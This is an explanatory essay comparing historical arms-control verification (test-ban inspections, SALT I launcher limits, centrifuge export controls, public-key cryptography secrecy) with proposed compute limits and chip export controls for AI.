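Satellites could count missile sites without anyone's permission, but they could not detect underground nuclear tests. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

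Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The number of inspections still affected the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would then have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Calculation alone cannot settle whether 55% is enough, because that depends on how much harm a few secret tests could do, how severely other countries would punish a cheat, and how much the inspectors might learn about unrelated military secrets.

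Opponents of a test ban also used technical uncertainty to argue against it. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and the consequences of being caught.

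### Why the 1972 limits counted launchers

The first agreement to limit long-range missiles did not use inspectors. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. The treaty text, FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both countries from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July. This froze the United States at 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and was to last five years.

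Each country would use "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with these means or to impede them through deliberate concealment. A roof can block a satellite's view, so the promise about concealment mattered almost as much as the cameras.

Launchers suited this method because a silo stays where it is, serves no civilian purpose and takes a long time to build. In 1961 American analysts estimated that a launch site took at least 18 months to build, long enough for satellites to pass over it many times. The missiles themselves can sit in a warehouse, out of satellites' view. According to an internal CIA history (1975), American agencies had already begun to focus on launchers in their estimates of late 1959, because launchers mattered more militarily than the total number of missiles.

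Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. It started deploying them in 1970, on a new version of Minuteman, while the talks were under way, and the agreement did not limit them.

MIRVs made attacking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all the other side's silos would take 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With three, it would take 667, and the attacker would have 333 left.

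The agreement left MIRVs out partly because warheads were hard to count, but also because each side proposed a ban that the other was bound to refuse. A test ban would have avoided the counting problem, because radars and ships could watch missile tests from a distance and neither country would have trusted an untested design. In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRVs, offered to ban production but not testing. Nobody could have checked that ban, and it would have let the Soviet Union catch up on the technology by testing.

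In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not want to ban MIRVs because they saw them as a way back to American superiority. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In June 1972 the White House calculated that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700, although the Soviet Union had more launchers. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

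The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974, about four years after the Americans. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). American leaders had overestimated the Soviet Union in 1960, but Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how quickly it would develop MIRVs. The SALT agreement did stop the growth in silos. American officials noted in *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) that their country had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so the freeze barely constrained the United States and the Soviet Union may have given up more.

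### What outsiders could see of a training run

Several proposals for international agreements on AI use a similar method. They limit computation, which outsiders may be able to measure, as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which are much harder to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, at 10^24 arithmetic operations. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to find hidden chips under such agreements.

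The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting AI systems, but a weaker one to limiting chips, which are one of those inputs. Still, AI's generality is the main difference from 1972, because a data centre, unlike a missile silo, has many uses.

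A large data centre is about as visible to satellites as a missile field. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are harder to identify, because the cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

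Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. In the table below, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that.

| H100 chips in one place | Visible to satellites? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless hidden | 3 days | 8 years |
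| 1,000 | Seldom | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | No | 10 months | 790 years |

A country could break the limit of 10^24 within a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss. To break the limit of 10^27 in under a year, it would need a site of roughly 100,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. The size at which satellites can spot a site is uncertain, because the estimate comes from one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

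A cheat could also divide a large training run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that as this technique improves, even data centres with a few hundred chips may be hard to exempt from monitoring. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using suppliers' records to find hidden sites, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

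Sales records are a useful check because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for about 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

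A data centre can use the same chips to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and both look much the same from orbit. A training run is therefore harder to verify by satellite than a missile silo, and in this respect is more like an underground nuclear test. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as possible with today's technology. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, so an agreement would probably also need usage records or devices attached to the chips, which depend on the other side's cooperation.

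Daley expects the dispute of 1963 to return in a worse form. Records that show whether a training run stayed under the limit could also show how a company trains its models, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Governments will therefore restrict access, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which will increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis makes both problems worse because it extracts more secrets from the same records. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond compliance and lets the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

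The 1972 agreement also shows how a limit can become less effective when it covers only what is easy to count. It limited missiles, but each permitted missile came to carry more warheads. Similarly, a fixed limit on training computation will allow more capable AI as training methods improve. Negotiators could lower the limit, but it would then apply to more of the smaller sites that satellites cannot see. AI companies can also improve a model by giving it more computing time when it answers, which a limit on training does not cover.

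Another difference is that a satellite could spot a silo long before it held a working missile, while a training run may last only weeks and the resulting model can be copied immediately. Daley therefore thinks monitors would have to detect a forbidden run while it was still going on.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, notes that the main obstacles to checking nuclear agreements have been political rather than technical, and expects the same for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), a much smaller step than limiting either side's work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, call for research on verification that both countries can trust. The Group of Scientific Experts offers a precedent, having spent two decades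 developing and testing methods that governments later adopted for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley wants similar joint trials for AI before governments harden their positions, but in short cycles, because the technology is changing too fast to wait twenty years.

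## The gas centrifuge: export controls against many small programmes

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that concentrates uranium-235, slightly for power station fuel or highly for bombs. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't easily tell a small centrifuge plant from any other industrial building. With many countries to watch, governments therefore tried to stop centrifuges from spreading mainly by restricting the knowledge and equipment needed to build them.

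### From one failed laboratory to twenty countries

The Manhattan Project at first favoured the centrifuge, and in 1941 its managers gave the method nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, which later replaced it. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research into what went wrong by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist. All the work went to Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia, where the machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. Kemp found that the engineering ideas that later solved the problem all predated the project, so wartime industry could probably have built a working centrifuge. The Americans had funded several methods but usually assigned each to a single laboratory, which made it hard to tell whether a failure was due to the method or to bad luck in that attempt.

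German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union made the centrifuge reliable in the early 1950s. One of them, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, went free in 1956. The US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington to describe the work, then hired him to repeat it at Beams's university, and much of what he wrote there was unclassified. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes how a team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, a government contractor, then got a linked group of centrifuges running efficiently within 15 months.

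By 1960 American officials saw a danger that centrifuges would spread, and one estimated that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop them. West German and Dutch engineers were already doing so openly to make reactor fuel, so American secrecy alone would achieve little. The State Department expected West Germany to resist classifying the work, because its neighbours might take secrecy as a sign of a weapons programme. The United States and its European allies reached an understanding on controls that year, but the National Security Archive notes that it did not prevent the most damaging theft.

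Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. After India's nuclear test of 1974, he copied its blueprints, took them home to Pakistan and used European suppliers to equip a plant. Kemp and two colleagues recount in Physics Today (2008) that he later sold parts and designs to Iran and Libya. Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap, but got help from disaffected German engineers. Other countries, such as Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges independently. By Kemp's count, at least twenty countries had built or acquired the technology by 2012.

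### Kemp's study

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines whether controls on technology could have stopped this spread. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, the machine's technical demands, and formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

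Kemp concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary manufacturing improved while the requirements for a basic centrifuge stayed the same. Existing policies would not have stopped the programmes that succeeded.

More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently. Summaries of the study give slightly different totals, perhaps because they count different things. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, 14 acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which does not strictly rule out foreign help.

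The teams were often tiny at first. Australia's programme began with two people and had three to six researchers during its first three years, while Brazil's began with 10 to 20. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year, for as little as $20 million in 2014. By comparison, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people.

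Building a whole plant takes longer than getting a few machines to run. Union Carbide twice estimated how many years different types of country would need to produce bomb material.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
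| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The estimates support Kemp's view of the industrial countries, and they imply that American secrecy, where it held, delayed others by two or three years. They give less support to his claim about nearly all states. In 1964 Union Carbide thought that the least industrial countries could not succeed alone, so Kemp's claim about them depends on how far their industries have developed since.

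### The case for controls

Most of the countries that developed centrifuges alone were not the ones that controls were meant to stop. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, notes that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, and that Brazil and India may do so too. Perhaps smuggling was just quicker than invention, in which case better controls would only have delayed these countries. But some of them may have been unable to develop centrifuges alone. Iraq's programme floundered until the German engineers arrived, and Libya failed even though it had bought from Khan.

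Kemp treats Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions. He thinks their own political and bureaucratic institutions held them back, since a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that controls can make such weaknesses worse. These two countries are a much larger share of the few that wanted centrifuges for a bomb than of the roughly twenty programmes overall.

The cost is also disputed. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. That is over ten times Kemp's figure, though Acton may be counting a whole development programme and Kemp a single small plant. Brazil's small team grew to between 100 and 150 people, and the programme had cost about $250 million by 2005. Many governments could afford that, but it would be a serious obstacle for a poor country or a private group.

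Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. Kemp accepts that the controls force countries to solve every problem themselves and keep the best centrifuges out of reach. The controls also hinder other routes to a bomb. But a delay helps only if other governments know about the programme and use the time. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987, and its programme stayed secret until 2002.

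Controls may even reduce warning time. Buying on the black market exposes a country to informers and intercepted shipments, as Iraq feared when it refused Khan's offer. A country that makes its own parts avoids that risk. Stricter controls could therefore push the most determined and capable countries towards programmes that are slower but harder to detect.

Governments can also control a technology earlier, when they decide whether to develop it at all. Acton describes how American regulators licensed a plant to enrich uranium with lasers in 2012 without considering whether its success would encourage other countries to copy it. The company's own assessment of that risk was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The Atomic Energy Commission was similarly careless in 1958, when it let Zippe publish results that would help anyone who read them.

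### Why so few countries built bombs

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than half the number that have had centrifuges. Kemp argues that this is because motives matter more than access. Most countries that could build a bomb seem content to know they could. Building one would put at risk the close economic and security ties that many of them have with the United States, and nearly all have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to do it. Kemp therefore wants governments to reduce the threats that make countries want a bomb, and to make seeking one a disgrace instead of a mark of status.

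Kemp cites chemical weapons as a precedent for such a norm because, he says, the few dictators who built them became outcasts and their regimes collapsed. This is a poor precedent, since the United States also built a large chemical arsenal without becoming an outcast or collapsing.

The treaty's record is better evidence. Jenkins counted only nine members that had been suspected of secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria had stopped well short of a weapon. The count seems to omit North Korea, which joined the treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, very few of the treaty's roughly 190 members have cheated.

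*The threat of nuclear proliferation* reports that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten launched since then have. The count evidently leaves out the wartime German and Japanese efforts. These figures also count against the idea that access to technology decides the outcome, because the technology had become easier and the later projects should therefore have done better.

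Supporters of controls can cite the same figures, because the later projects faced inspections and export controls that the earlier ones did not. The later projects also came from a different set of countries, since many of the most capable governments that wanted a bomb already had one. Ten projects are too few to separate these explanations.

A contributor to Physics Today argues for addressing proliferation and the motives behind it at the same time, comparing them to a symptom and its disease. Libya suggests how this can work. Its programme had achieved little by the time Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to dismantle it, and he might have been less willing to give up a working plant.

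### Chips are harder to make than centrifuges

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares these chips to the enriched uranium and plutonium in a bomb, and argues that export controls have helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. Kemp's study casts doubt on how much the controls contributed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead compares an AI chip to a single centrifuge, which might seem to make the prospects for control even worse.

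But chips are far harder to make than centrifuges. A country can build basic centrifuges with ordinary tools, whereas advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the American controls require the cooperation of four other producers, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. It also lists several bottlenecks, including the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chip technology also keeps advancing, so a country that masters an old design is still behind. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, cites a forecast that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

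Whether the shortage has slowed Chinese AI developers much is less clear. Anthropic thinks it has, and reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. Yet in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at only "at least several months". It attributes this to evasion:

- American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China.
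- Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover sales of chips and not remote use.
- Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls, so it is not a neutral source. Its explanation is also hard to disprove, because it could cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow gap as evidence that they have loopholes. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the leaks, arguing that advances in machine learning were eroding the American advantage and that Chinese companies would respond to each new restriction by using chips just below the limit.

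A rough calculation shows how far behind a chip shortage alone should leave a developer. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If both sides learn these methods at the same time, a side with a fraction of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once the compute needed has fallen to that fraction of its present level. The table uses one-eleventh, a study's estimate, cited by Anthropic, of China's position if the United States tightens its controls, and one twenty-fifth, which is Huawei's 4%. The rates of improvement are illustrative.

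| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay with 1/11 of the compute | Delay with 1/25 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 26 months | 35 months |
| 6-fold | 16 months | 22 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 17 months |

All these delays are longer than the "several months" that Anthropic reports. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, a six-month delay implies that the leader has only about 2.4 times as much compute. Smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation could all help to explain the difference. Chinese developers might also put a larger share of their chips into one training run. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, because without them the same companies would have had more chips and might have drawn level. But there is much stronger evidence that they are short of chips than that the shortage has held their models back for long.

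The calculation also shows that even a control nobody evades can only delay an ability, because the compute needed eventually falls to what the other side has. The same happened with centrifuges as ordinary industry caught up with a fixed requirement. A relative lead could last longer, since the leader is improving too. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That may matter a great deal in a contest between states. For a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, such as an AI model that can help to make a biological weapon, it would provide one or two years to prepare.

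Motives are a much weaker restraint on AI than they were on the bomb. Most countries that mastered the centrifuge never wanted a weapon badly enough to build one. Even so, peaceful demand made control difficult, because a plant that fuels one commercial reactor can also make enough material for dozens of bombs a year. Governments and companies want capable AI for everyday work, and few would give it up for good relations with the United States. If Kemp's approach is useful for AI, it is probably against particular applications that most governments already condemn, such as biological weapons.

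## Public-key cryptography: a secret invention made again in public

Cryptography scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the 1970s, the sender and the reader first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver by a safe route. The key was a number or machine setting that controlled the scrambling. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. It now protects most payments on the internet.

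Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and Americans outside government invented it again between 1974 and 1977. It required no special materials or equipment, such as uranium or centrifuges, so a government that wanted to stop it spreading could restrict only papers, software and products.

### A key exchange with small numbers

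The simplest method depends on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree to use the numbers 29 and 2. They will raise numbers to a power, divide the result by 29 and keep only the remainder.

1. Alice secretly picks 5. She works out 2^5 = 32 and sends Bob the remainder, 3.
2. Bob secretly picks 12. He works out 2^12 = 4,096 and sends Alice the remainder, 7.
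3. Alice raises Bob's 7 to her secret power: 7^5 = 16,807, which leaves 16.
4. Bob raises Alice's 3 to his secret power: 3^12 = 531,441, which also leaves 16.

Both now have 16, because both have in effect calculated 2^(5 × 12). They can use 16 as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7 but neither secret power. With numbers this small she can find Alice's by trial, since successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 3. In practice the number in place of 29 has 600 digits or more. Alice can still do her calculation by squaring repeatedly. A power 1,600 binary digits long takes her at most about 3,200 multiplications, while an eavesdropper trying every such power would need up to 2^1600 attempts. Faster attacks exist, but nobody has published one that is fast enough on an ordinary computer.

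Another method, RSA, gives each person a public key that anyone can use to scramble a message and a private key that unscrambles it. The private key comes from two large prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. The owner can also digitally sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

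### The invention at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage all the keys they needed. James Ellis recalled in his 1987 memoir, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, that everyone at GCHQ thought it obvious that secure messages required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, whose unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and then subtract it. Because the receiver took part in the scrambling, only he could remove the noise, and he needed no key to do it.

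Ellis wondered whether the same could work for written messages, and one night in bed he found a proof that it could. The proof, which he circulated in 1970, uses three gigantic lookup tables that anyone may see. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient looks up this entry together with the original random number in the third table and finds the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper cannot work backwards to the random number. Ellis had shown that such tables could exist, but not how to replace them with a calculation that anyone could carry out.

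His colleagues failed to find one for more than three years. In the autumn of 1973 Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem from his mentor and solved it at home that evening, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. His short paper, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), describes what is essentially RSA. Two months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed a method based on powers, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). This method required three transmissions, and Williamson later simplified it into the exchange between Alice and Bob above.

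### The invention in the open

In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a version of the idea as a project for a computer security course. He dropped the course after the lecturer rejected the proposal, as he recounts in *Public-Key Cryptography*. In his scheme, one person sends, say, a million puzzles, each of which hides a key and takes a million steps to solve. The other person solves one at random and announces its label, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper cannot tell which puzzle carries that label and has to solve half a million of them on average, which takes 500 billion steps. *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* showed that the eavesdropper's work grows as the square of the users' work. This gives the users an advantage, though a far smaller one than Alice and Bob have.

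A journal rejected Merkle's paper in 1975 after an anonymous expert warned that sending key information openly was "extremely dangerous". The journal eventually published it, almost three years after he first submitted it. By then, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford had presented the general concept in June 1976 and published the key exchange that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT took up the problem and had developed RSA by April 1977.

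| Idea | In secret at GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 (Merkle's proposal); June 1976 (first public paper) | Nearly 5 years; over 6 years |
| A system based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simple key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is the least certain. Ellis says that Williamson thought of the exchange long before writing it down. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dates Diffie and Hellman's solution to August 1976, the same month as Williamson's paper.

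GCHQ took 46 months to get from the concept to a practical system, while the Americans took ten months from their first public paper. Cocks worked out the system in an evening, so most of GCHQ's delay came from getting the question to someone with the right mathematics. Publication made the question available to any mathematician. The Americans may also have had an easier task, since computing had advanced by 1976.

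### Did either group know of the other?

There is good evidence that the public inventors did not draw on the secret work. Merkle was a student whose lecturer and referee both failed to see the point of his idea, and a leaked secret is unlikely to have surfaced that way. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, and they soon proved him wrong. Cocks learned about RSA from Scientific American. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA, which knew of the British work, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified material.

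Some historians doubted GCHQ's claim. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997 and at first published web versions of the papers, not the originals, so nobody could rule out later improvements. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reports this complaint but adds that Diffie accepted the claim. An NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976, which Bomgardner describes, is better evidence because its author, Andrew Arenth, had no reason then to invent a British precedent. He credited Williamson's 1974 paper with a method based on raising numbers to powers and concluded that the idea was no longer secret.

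Cocks was answering Ellis's question and the MIT group was answering Diffie and Hellman's, so there were three separate starts, by Ellis, by Merkle, and by Diffie and Hellman. Secrecy gives poor protection to an idea that a few people can work out again with pencil and paper. The Soviet atomic programme had detailed reports from spies and still took four years to catch up. In cryptography nothing seems to have leaked, yet outsiders reproduced the whole British invention within about seven years of Ellis's proof.

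### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ shared Cocks's method with its allies but did not use it. Cocks told Chalkdust that his colleagues considered it seriously and decided, correctly at the time, that it cost too much. It would have needed special hardware and still been slow, and the idea was meant to save money on distributing keys. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) estimated that one exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes, though he called part of the calculation guesswork.

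Five minutes would have been bearable for a key that lasted all day, so speed was probably not the only obstacle. Williamson wrote in the same paper that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove the method secure. In 1981 lecturers at the NSA told staff that they too were unsure. Nobody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, but few people had tried, because there was no money in it. The lecturers also worried that someone could send out a key while posing as somebody else.

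Publication eased these worries in a way that secrecy could not. Once RSA was public, mathematicians had a reason to attack it, and its survival gave people grounds to trust it. Digital signatures offered a way to expose impostors. Schneier says in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of them. He also says that the British did not see their invention as a way to solve key management, but Ellis and Cocks both say that this was its purpose.

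Even the military learned about public-key cryptography from published work. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms treaties first read about it in Scientific American. By 1986 RSA was running inside monitoring boxes buried around a Soviet nuclear test site. Britain gained almost nothing from its lead of several years, because GCHQ saw no urgent use for the method and could not test it properly in private.

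### The NSA and the researchers

The NSA read foreign governments' messages, and it feared that published research would teach those governments to use better codes. In 1975 it claimed that it alone had the authority to fund cryptography research, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic work, found no basis for this. The NSA did get to see grant proposals. Rivest had not yet invented RSA when he wrote his, and according to an internal NSA history, the agency passed it without comment because the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

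In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's work. He gave only his home address and warned that papers on cryptography might break the laws on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal, but added that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him. Merkle was by then a student at Stanford, and at a conference that October Hellman read out his paper and another student's while the two students stood beside him on stage. The government took no action. Meyer had apparently written on his own initiative, although he had been urging the same policy inside the agency.

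The letter delayed nothing and brought the research more publicity. When Scientific American described RSA that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional to make researchers get permission before publishing ideas they had developed privately (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

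Officials did silence a few inventors for a time. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also had a bill drafted that would have let a new board suppress sensitive research for up to five years. Congress and President Carter's administration wanted less military control over trade and universities, and the bill never became law.

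### Voluntary review before publication

Inman then tried persuasion. A group of academics and one NSA lawyer agreed on a trial scheme in which authors could send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for a review. Authors didn't have to take part or accept the changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

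Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers, including two that the NSA objected to. The authors and the agency settled both cases. Pierce wrote two years later that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Wallerstein's count is more convincing, because the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, and Pierce was quoting a 1982 book, from when the scheme was new.

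But review did little to slow the field. The two most important methods were already public, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could still be published. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted about ten years and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The NSA achieved more by influencing technical standards. While IBM was developing the cipher that became the American standard in 1977, the NSA asked it to shorten the key from 64 binary digits to 48, and they settled on 56. Removing a digit halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so removing eight made a search 256 times easier. Banks and other businesses adopted the standard because they wanted equipment that worked together, and the NSA did not have to suppress anyone's research. But as computers became cheaper, more people could exploit the weakness. In 1998 a civil liberties group built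 a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

### The Clipper chip and the export rules

By the 1990s the argument had moved from papers to products. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but allow the police to decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard.

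Few people wanted the chip. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that American officials could tap, and anyone who wanted privacy could use a different product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could block police access by forging a field that the chip checked with only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. The administration soon gave up on the chip, which had delayed little except a secure telephone that AT&T redesigned to use it. In Britain, GCHQ pressed before the 1997 election for a ban on public-key encryption unless the state held the keys, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, but that plan also failed.

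Export rules had a larger effect. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The 1977 standard allowed 65,536 times as many possible keys. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions, so the rules also weakened products sold in the United States.

The export rules failed to stop free encryption software from leaving the country. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Printed books were exempt from the rules, so supporters published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. American courts also began to treat code as a form of speech.

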